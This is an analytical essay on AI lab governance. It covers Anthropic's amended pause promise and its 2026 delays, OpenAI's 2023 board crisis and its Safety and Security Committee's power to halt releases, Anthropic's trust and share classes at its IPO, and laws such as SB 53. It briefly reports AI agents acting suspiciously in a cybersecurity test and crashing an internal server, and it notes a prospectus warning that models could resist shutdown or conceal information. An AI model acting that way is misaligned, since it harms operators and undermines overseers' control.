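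This is much better evidence than the summer pauses were that Anthropic will give something up when no rule requires it. It is still weak evidence about what the company would do if it were falling behind. Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will judge for itself whether the result is satisfactory. It had also kept releasing new models in the preceding months, including updates to its best ones.

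At the same time, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, to keep AI from speeding up its own development too quickly for people to follow. The rule is clear, but Amodei, the company's chief executive, thinks the law should require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long. If a developer finished a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of this work for about 12% of each cycle, compared with 50% to 75% under Amodei's recommendation. Anthropic says it may lengthen its wait.

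Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop it first, because the benefits are great and because he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This is another conditional promise, but it depends on a change of mind among people who built a company on the opposite belief, rather than on a test result. Thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would discover that he was wrong.

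Anthropic may still put more of this in writing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic's October roadmap includes a policy framework on the pace of development, due in January 2027.

### What an amendable promise is worth

When a company can amend a promise, the consequences of amending it take the place of the penalty for breaking it. To amend its promise to pause, Anthropic needed a board vote, had to publish the change, and risked losing the trust of employees who had joined partly because of the promise. Suppose those consequences were equivalent to losing $500m, and a pause would cost $50m a week. The company would then keep its promise through a pause of up to ten weeks, and amend it to avoid a longer one.

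The 2023 promise had no such limit. When Anthropic announced the policy, it said the safeguards for ASL-4 might depend on unsolved research problems, so a pause could have lasted for years. The promise was probably believable for a pause of weeks, but never very believable for one that long. Anthropic's pauses in 2026 were all initially expected to last weeks.

Even so, the promise had effects that outlasted it. It gave Anthropic a reason to build its ASL-3 safeguards early, and it meant the company had to withdraw it publicly and give reasons that others could dispute. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, also notes that policies of this kind became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

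A promise that a company can't keep can do harm, though. Regulators may hold back because they rely on it, and it can bias the tests. If crossing a threshold would mean pausing for years, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the model is just below it, especially when the judgment is as subjective as Anthropic said it had become by February 2026. Under version 3, staff can call a risk high without automatically triggering a pause, so they have less reason to play it down.

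One drawback of the weaker promise is that it is hard to break. If Anthropic had trained a model in 2024 without the safeguards it had promised, employees and journalists could have pointed to the sentence it had violated. A company that promises only to describe its risks and explain its decisions can keep that promise even if those decisions lead to a disaster.

On balance, a weaker promise that a company keeps is better than a stronger one it drops when the time comes, because people can plan around the first. But Anthropic could have promised a pause of fixed length, perhaps 60 days, whenever a model crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready, whatever competitors were doing. To then resume without the safeguards, it would have needed approval from both the board and the trust, and would have had to publish an explanation. A careless rival would have gained two months at most.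 In November, Anthropic volunteered for a delay of at least six weeks, so it could probably have promised one.

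## OpenAI's board and its power to stop a release

Anthropic's managers needed their board's agreement to withdraw the promise to pause. OpenAI's directors have more direct power, because a committee of them can stop a model's release. In 2023, an earlier OpenAI board used its strongest power by dismissing the chief executive, but had to reverse the decision within days.

### A board that answered to no investors

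OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Donations could not pay for the compute it wanted, so in March 2019, according to OpenAI's timeline, it announced a "capped-profit" company inside the nonprofit. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors, and the nonprofit would receive anything above the cap.

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled its for-profit company. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The directors owed no duty to investors, who could not vote them out, and OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13bn but had no seat on the board.

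In principle, this design largely solves the problem of time inconsistency. When holding back a model becomes expensive, investors bear the loss, and the directors have no duty to protect them from it. But the company still relied on Microsoft for compute and paid its staff partly in stakes that gained value as the business grew.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. According to an account by Greg Brockman, the board's chairman, whom the four had left out, Sutskever texted Altman on Thursday night to arrange a call for noon the next day, and then told him that he was fired and that the news would go out very soon (Fortune, 2023). In its announcement, the board said Altman had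 not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, but it gave no examples.

The board could legally replace the chief executive without the consent of Microsoft, the investors or the staff. Over the weekend it appointed two interim successors, first Mira Murati and then Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.

Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and said their colleagues would be welcome too. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Many employees were loyal to Altman or thought the board had been reckless, but they also had money at risk. Employees had been about to sell some of their stakes to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86bn, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

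The directors could still have refused. According to the employees' letter, they had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This was a defensible statement of their legal duties, but most of the staff would have continued the same research at Microsoft, whose board answers to shareholders. The directors would have lost control of the work without making it any safer.

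Altman returned after five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary. The old board had no successor whom the staff trusted and no public evidence to justify its decision, and better preparation might have helped it. Toner later said the directors had kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them.

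### Why the board acted

According to Fortune, anonymous sources told Bloomberg at the time that AI safety was central to the dispute, and that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how quickly to commercialise OpenAI's products. After taking over, Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, and Altman rejoined the board the same day. WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown of trust led to his dismissal, rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved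 too fast, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the evidence, because OpenAI did not release the full findings.

Toner was more specific in an interview that May, saying the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about safety processes. Other former colleagues testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in 2026. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, and Murati said Altman had "undermined" her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

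These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the directors may have had a safety reason to act without objecting to any particular product. Part-time directors learn most of what they know about safety from the chief executive, as Boeing's did, so a board that doubts his word can't judge whether a release is safe. Toner said in her deposition that the mission was "deeply related" to safety, Courthouse News reported.

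### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the month the company disbanded the Superalignment team. The committee's members were Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. According to Fortune (2024), they had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards before making recommendations to the full board. The committee could only advise, and Altman was helping to review the company he ran.

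In September 2024, Altman left OpenAI's safety committee, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. Peters reported in The Verge that the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command, and that the company's leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. OpenAI called the committee independent, and no manager sat on it, but its members were still directors of the company.

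### What the 2025 agreements require

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a more conventional structure so that it could raise more money. Under this plan, the nonprofit would have given up control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have sued to stop this. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, and in October the two officials agreed not to object to a revised version in exchange for commitments from the company.

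OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it, worth $130bn at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares rather than the size of its stake. As long as it holds those shares, it alone may appoint the company's directors, and it may also remove them, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

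The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. Under the memorandum, it can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even when a model has passed the company's own risk thresholds, and it doesn't need to show that managers broke a rule. This power is stronger than anything in the Preparedness Framework, which leaves the decision to management.

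It is less clear whether a release can go ahead if the committee does nothing. The memorandum also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which suggests that a release needs the committee's agreement. But a power to halt a release implies that it will go ahead unless the committee acts. A separate contract between the Foundation and the company sets out the details. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy, but OpenAI has not published it.

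The committee's power beyond releases is also unclear, which matters because the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", so it could presumably object to a training run or an internal test, but halting a release is the only stoppage mentioned in the memorandum.

The committee's information rights have a similar gap. Its chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and that board's committees, and receives everything the board receives, including anything on safety. Managers therefore can't tell the company's directors about a danger while hiding it from the committee, but they could still hide it from both. The memorandum gives the committee no explicit right to question engineers or see raw test results, although the unpublished contract might.

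The committee can probably get help if it wants it. The company must give the Foundation the staff and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement. Kolter testified in May 2026 that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, according to Lopatto and Field of The Verge. But those people work for the company, and the committee's members are part-time directors.

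*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers and campaigners critical of the restructuring, called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan. Not For Private Gain (2026) later found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It also quoted testimony from Taylor, who chairs both boards, that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". This description is worrying because the Foundation's main safety power is to overrule the company.

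OpenAI cannot cancel the agreement alone, and either side can take disputes to a San Francisco court. In that respect, the committee's power is closer to a binding requirement than the compute pledge or the Preparedness Framework is. But the Foundation only has to give California advance notice before materially changing the committee's authority. Abolishing the power to halt releases would contradict the agreement's text, but narrowing it might not.

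### A duty to consider only the mission

OpenAI Group's charter must set a stricter standard than the balancing rule for ordinary public benefit corporations. On safety and security issues, its directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The same standard applies to the committee's decisions.

This rule matters because most of the directors serve on both boards. Without it, a director who wanted to delay a model for the Foundation's sake might feel obliged to approve it for the company's. The rule makes the two duties agree, at least on safety issues, but the memorandum doesn't define that term. Whether to release a model with weak safeguards is clearly a safety issue, but whether to set a launch date before testing starts, or give safety researchers more compute, is easier to treat as a business matter.

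The mission can also support a quick release. A director could argue that OpenAI needs revenue to stay at the forefront, and must stay there for AGI to benefit everyone. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) quotes Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, as writing that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", and describes OpenAI as suggesting that broad release is one of the better ways to make AI safe. They may sincerely believe this, and it may be right for some models. But a director who considers only the mission can then reach the same decision as one who considers only profit.

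The wording of the mission therefore matters in practice. In February 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. American nonprofits describe their missions in their annual tax returns, and OpenAI had earlier described its mission there as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its return for 2024, OpenAI describes the mission only as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

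The shorter wording is weak evidence that OpenAI cares less about safety. It matches the mission in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which covers safety in a separate section. A summary on a tax form also doesn't change a nonprofit's legal purpose, which its certificate of incorporation defines. According to the memorandum, that purpose stays the same. The tax return covers a year before the attorneys general finished their review. The removal of the phrase about financial return is at least as interesting, because that phrase described the feature of the old structure that investors liked least.

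### Who sits on both boards

In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez, head of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the American bank BNY, to both boards. The company was preparing to list its shares, and in August Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner. Companies commonly appoint executives of large, regulated firms before a listing, and bankers have more experience than most executives of working under a regulator that can block their decisions.

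Both of their companies are also OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain counted ten Foundation directors at that point, six of them with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Every director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that both states had required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board.

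OpenAI filled that place on 9 September with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the company until 2021. He also joined the committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

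The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* called this the bare minimum, because only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are not also on the company's board. If nobody has left the committee, three of its five members sit on both boards, so Kolter and Christiano could not halt a release without support from at least one of those three. Still, Christiano has the technical knowledge to notice when a briefing leaves something out, and he stated his view of the risk publicly before he had anything to vote on.

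### What the committee has delayed

Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, said in October 2025 that the Foundation's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed. There is now some evidence that the Foundation has succeeded on a smaller scale.

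Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said that its questions or requests for more data had held up a model before the final review on many other occasions, and that the committee had met no pushback. He was under oath, but he was describing his own committee's work in a case where OpenAI was the defendant. He did not say which models the committee had delayed, for how long or why, so the requests could have involved anything from a few days' wait for paperwork to a serious dispute.

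Even so, a limited power may be more useful than a drastic one. Delaying a model by two weeks doesn't threaten every employee's job and savings, as dismissing Altman did. Managers can accept a short delay without embarrassment, and directors can ask for one before they are certain something is wrong.

The public does not know whether the committee has ever permanently stopped a model, or what part it played in most of the events of 2026. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, but has not said whether anyone had told the committee about the warning signs. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity by agents to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed such tests three days later. None of these decisions involved a release, so under the 2024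 arrangements managers may not have needed to consult the committee.

It is not publicly known whether the committee asked for the August pause or the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, TechCrunch reported in September that the committee has the final say over releases such as GPT-6 Astra, and that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. The committee presumably approved GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could publish each delay's date, length and general reason without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

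A stock market listing will test the arrangement further. New shareholders will not be able to vote the directors out unless the Foundation agrees to create shares with that right. But OpenAI was worth $852bn in 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), about ten times its value in the sale planned for November 2023. A board decision that cut the company's value by a given percentage would therefore cost employees far more than it would have then. Once the shares trade publicly, employees would see the loss within minutes. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing.

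California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The memorandum requires senior managers to meet his office every quarter and give it timely information. Bonta alleges in his complaint that the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI developer has found. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the case goes to trial, it may reveal what the committee knew before July, and perhaps the contract that defines the committee's power.

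## Anthropic's trust and its stock market listing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, chooses some of Anthropic's directors and relies on them to oversee the managers. It cannot halt a model's release, a power that OpenAI gives to a committee of its directors. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it kept the trust but gave its seven co-founders a majority of shareholder votes on most matters.

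### The 2023 design

Anthropic argued that customers, workers and suppliers can demand terms that account for harm the company does them. Members of the public often have no contract with it, and only stockholders can elect, remove or sue its directors. In 2023 Anthropic therefore created the trust as what it called "a different kind of stockholder", whose purpose is the company's public mission.

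The trust has five trustees, with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Their Class T shares at first let them choose one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed and the company raised money, giving the trust a majority within four years. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, who included Paul Christiano, now a director of OpenAI's Foundation. Trustees serve one-year terms and must consult the company before electing their successors.

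The trustees also get advance notice of some major decisions and can ask for any information they reasonably need. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were the company's outside lawyers on the project, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential data. If the trustees neglect their purpose, the company or a large enough group of long-standing stockholders can go to court, but members of the public can't.

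Stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agreed. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" because the trust was an experiment and might turn out badly. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power, but neither Anthropic's announcement nor the lawyers' account gave a percentage. With enough votes, investors who stood to lose from a delay could therefore weaken the body most likely to support it.

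### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of shares. Some carry a financial stake, and others carry only voting rights.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share; together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
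| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

The Class F share's votes rise in proportion to the number of Class A shares, so the founders keep their majority however much stock Anthropic sells. If the Class A shares carry 1,000 votes, the Class F share carries about 1,004 (1,000 × 50.1 ÷ 49.9). The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that Anthropic's leaders had no extra voting power before the listing.

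The founders hold the share through Founder LLC, in which each has one vote. Any four of the seven can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs three other founders to agree with him. If no majority forms, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

Class E shares go to employees almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, according to the newsletter writer thezvi. He concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

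Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust elects four of the directors. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects only three of them directly. It nominates the fourth, but cannot appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Head Topics expects the founders to control. Although Head Topics is only a news aggregator, thezvi also describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the others.

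Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent, but Anthropic is using an exemption, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust can therefore fill only three of seven seats on its own, whereas the 2023 plan promised it three of five.

### A dispute over a launch

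Suppose the founders want to launch a model, but the directors chosen by the trust think its safeguards are too weak. Suppose also that directors side with whoever elected them, though in practice they may not.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to launch a model, and a launch they approve goes ahead unless the board steps in. The trustees can't step in themselves. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can advise the directors and urge them to hold a vote.

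The trust's three directors vote against the launch, and the three elected by shareholders vote for it. The deciding vote belongs to the director whose appointment required both the trust's nomination and the committee's consent.

If that director opposes the launch, the board can tell managers to hold the model back. The founders' 50.1% doesn't let them overrule the board, because shareholders elect directors and vote on resolutions but don't decide launches. The founders cannot remove the trust's three directors, and replacing the three they elect wouldn't help because those three already agree with them.

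If Dario Amodei launched the model anyway, the board could dismiss him, but the trust could not. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this limit on the trust's power in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, shortly after Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it designed the trust, told TheWrap that a similar crisis could happen at Anthropic.

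If the deciding director supports the launch, the company releases the model. The trust can replace its own three directors, but they already voted against the launch. Removing the deciding director would require the nominating committee's consent, which the founders could withhold.

The outcome therefore depends on one person whom both sides found acceptable. This seems a reasonable way to settle ordinary disagreements, but it is weaker protection in an emergency, because the founders will have helped choose the person who would have to stop them.

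Founders who lost the vote could still ask employees to help them overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff brought Altman back by threatening to leave, while Anthropic's would vote under rules set in advance. Employees who have pledged stock to charities may care more than most about the company's mission, but those charities also gain when the share price rises.

Anthropic's directors, unlike OpenAI's, must weigh shareholders' interests even on safety issues, so a director chosen by the trust has to consider what a delay would cost shareholders. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, the law protects Anthropic's board from liability if it makes informed, disinterested decisions and considers investors, the public benefit and the people the company affects.

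The board also has a safety and risk committee. Boeing's board had no such committee before the 737 MAX crashes. The members are Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, whom the trust appointed to the board. Narasimhan has experience with products that need a regulator's approval, but neither man is an AI researcher, so they will rely on others to judge whether a safeguard works.

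### How founder control ends

The founders' majority has no expiry date, but a 450-day transition to end it begins if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Anthropic then takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The whole process takes about 18 months. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

Four founders could therefore leave without triggering the provision. If the remaining three still decided by majority, two people would control 50.1% of the votes.

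Once the Class F share is gone, the Class E shares expire too. The trust keeps its right to appoint some directors, and Class A shareholders then elect the rest and decide general matters. The board divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder.

Thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic in practice once enough founders have left, but sees it as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health, and Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. People with that experience can judge whether managers are being honest with them, but they would need technical advice to find a flaw that the managers had missed.

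### The November listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had priced them at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and increased the offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million. The sale raised $81.3bn, a record for an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia brought in another $26bn.

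The total was therefore about $107bn, of which roughly $2bn went to existing shareholders who sold some of their stock. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep more, about $117bn after fees. The difference is about what the banks running the sale would have added by using their option to buy extra shares.

At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1tn counting only existing shares, and about $1.5tn counting those it may have to issue later. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and fell to $88.91 on the second. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the founders up to a year, but other employees could sell as much as 10% of their holdings immediately.

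### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term, and lower the value of Class A shares (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). The company might delay or abandon business opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Anthropic also said that advanced models could, in some conditions, resist shutdown or conceal information.

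These warnings don't oblige Anthropic to delay anything, and companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But the warnings should make it harder for shareholders to claim that Anthropic misled them if it later gives up revenue for safety.

The listing may also make it easier to sue the board for the opposite reason, neglecting its public purpose. Shareholders can bring such a suit if they hold 2% of the stock or $2m worth of it, and they can combine their holdings to qualify. At the offer price, $2m bought about 24,000 shares. A group of wealthy people worried about AI could now buy enough stock to sue, though the directors' legal protections would make the case hard to win.

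Thezvi thought Anthropic's prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and how much the company was willing to give up for safety. He took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow its development alone, that its main business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals otherwise. Five weeks later, Anthropic delayed its next model and limited how soon it would use new models to improve later ones, so it was willing to give up more than he had inferred from the prospectus.

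In the prospectus, Anthropic also describes its culture as an advantage, saying that safety and capability reinforce each other there. Growth will test that culture. Anthropic had around 300 employees in late 2023 and about 5,300 in September 2026, so more than nine in ten of the current staff joined after it announced the trust. The newer employees may care about safety as much as the early ones did, but they joined a far more valuable company, and some may have come mainly for the shares.

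### Revenue and compute obligations

Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2bn, about 13 times its revenue in the same period of 2025. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0bn, up 47% from the second quarter. The company made an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567m in the third. It reported a net loss of $104bn for the nine months, but most of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that convert into Anthropic shares.

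Press reports differed widely on how much Anthropic had promised to spend on compute. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported around $450bn in cloud agreements over seven to ten years, based on an early look at the draft prospectus. Reuters reported at least $518bn over ten years, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* added up the contracts with named suppliers and got about $637bn, while thezvi estimated roughly $800bn.

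These figures differ mainly because Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank until 2 November, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains. Until then, reporters had to work out a total from contracts described elsewhere in the prospectus. Some counted only cloud services, and some of the sums were minimums while others were maximums. The completed table showed $895.4bn in purchases and leases, the great majority for compute and infrastructure, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). This is the best figure because it is the company's own and the most recent. It leaves out another $150bn to $175bn that Anthropic might pay under contracts with no fixed amount, which would bring the total above $1tn.

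Of the $895.4bn, $69.8bn is due within 12 months, or about $17.5bn a quarter. That is slightly more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and more than three times the roughly $5bn it spent on infrastructure and compute that quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. Reuters reported that about 80% of the $518bn it counted was under contracts that Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay for even if it did not use the capacity.

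Anthropic could afford a short delay despite these obligations. It had $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised at least $105bn for itself in November. Together, these sums would cover the first year's payments more than three times over. The company could also use compute freed by a pause in training to serve customers or do safety research.

Anthropic can still afford a pause of months, as it promised in 2023, but probably not one of several years. If it paid the remaining $826bn evenly over the next nine years, it would owe about $92bn a year. Its third-quarter revenue amounts to $68bn a year, which also has to cover staff and other costs. Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing just to pay for the machines it has ordered.

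The obligations also affect safety work unrelated to pausing. If revenue falls short, Anthropic can't cut most of its payments for compute, so it would have to cut other spending, including staff. Safety teams would then compete for the remaining budget with teams whose products bring in money.

### What the structure protects against

Supporters of founder and trust control can point out that shareholders who want faster releases have almost no formal power. Even if all the other Class A shareholders voted together, they could not elect a director against the founders' wishes. Anthropic announced its costly delays 11 days after the listing, and no investor could vote the chief executive out over them. The delays are good evidence that the founders will sometimes put safety ahead of revenue. But because the founders did not resist the delays, they are weak evidence of whether the trust could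 make the founders do so.

Shareholders can still sell, and a fall in the share price would directly affect the founders and staff. Each founder holds between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Those holdings are worth about $20bn each at the offer price, so a 10% fall would cost each founder about $2bn. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so each would personally lose around $400m and charities would lose the rest. A lower share price would also make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and harder to attract staff with shares.

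Sceptics are more worried about the founders. Four people can direct most of the shareholder votes, and the trust needs a director acceptable to the founders' side before it can outvote them. Head Topics reported that Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on safety only up to a point. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

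No class of shares protects Anthropic from its suppliers either. Google and Amazon each owned stakes worth more than $100bn at the offer price, mostly without votes, but Anthropic also owes them money under contracts that neither the founders nor the trust can cancel by vote. Some suppliers are also lenders. Zinner reports that Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers Anthropic financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1bn of its stock.

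The structure therefore works well for a short pause that the founders want, because they can ignore shareholders' objections and have the cash to wait. It is much weaker if the founders oppose the pause or if the pause lasts for years. If the trust could fill its fourth seat without the nominating committee's consent, it would have the majority that Anthropic described in 2023. Anthropic could also negotiate the right to postpone compute payments during a safety pause. Suppliers would charge for this right, and the price would show how much Anthropic was willing to pay to keep the option of stopping.

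## Laws that hold AI companies to their own safety policies

Although members of the public cannot sue if Anthropic's trustees neglect their purpose, public officials in several places can now penalise an AI developer that departs from its own published safety policy. California, New York and Illinois have laws based on this idea, and the European Union uses a version of it. But when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it did so under much older laws.

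### Letting companies write the rules

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. Its full requirements apply to companies with more than $500m in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Legislators chose this approach because developers know more than officials about what their models can do, and a law that fixed particular tests in 2025 would soon have been out of date.

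Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a similar approach, enforced self-regulation, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In their version, a company writes rules suited to its own business, and a government agency approves them or sends them back as too weak. Breaking the approved rules is then illegal. SB 53 requires no such approval. The state can act if a developer publishes nothing, misdescribes its compliance or departs from its framework, but it cannot reject a framework for setting a low standard.

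Suppose one developer promises that its safeguards will block 99% of dangerous requests, while another promises "appropriate" safeguards. If both block 95%, their models are equally dangerous, but only the first developer has clearly broken its promise. A law that holds developers to their own policies can therefore penalize specific promises more than vague ones. How much this weakness matters depends on what else the law requires.

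### California, New York, Illinois and Europe

The table compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, whose final version borrows heavily from it, and with the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| What the developer must write | Danger thresholds, safeguards, security, response to incidents, internal governance | Largely the same | Similar topics, plus the level of risk it will accept |
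| Who must approve it | No one in particular | No one in particular | The company assigns responsibility; officials receive the text |
| May the developer weaken it? | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, with published reasons | Yes, with reasons, but it must remain state of the art |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |

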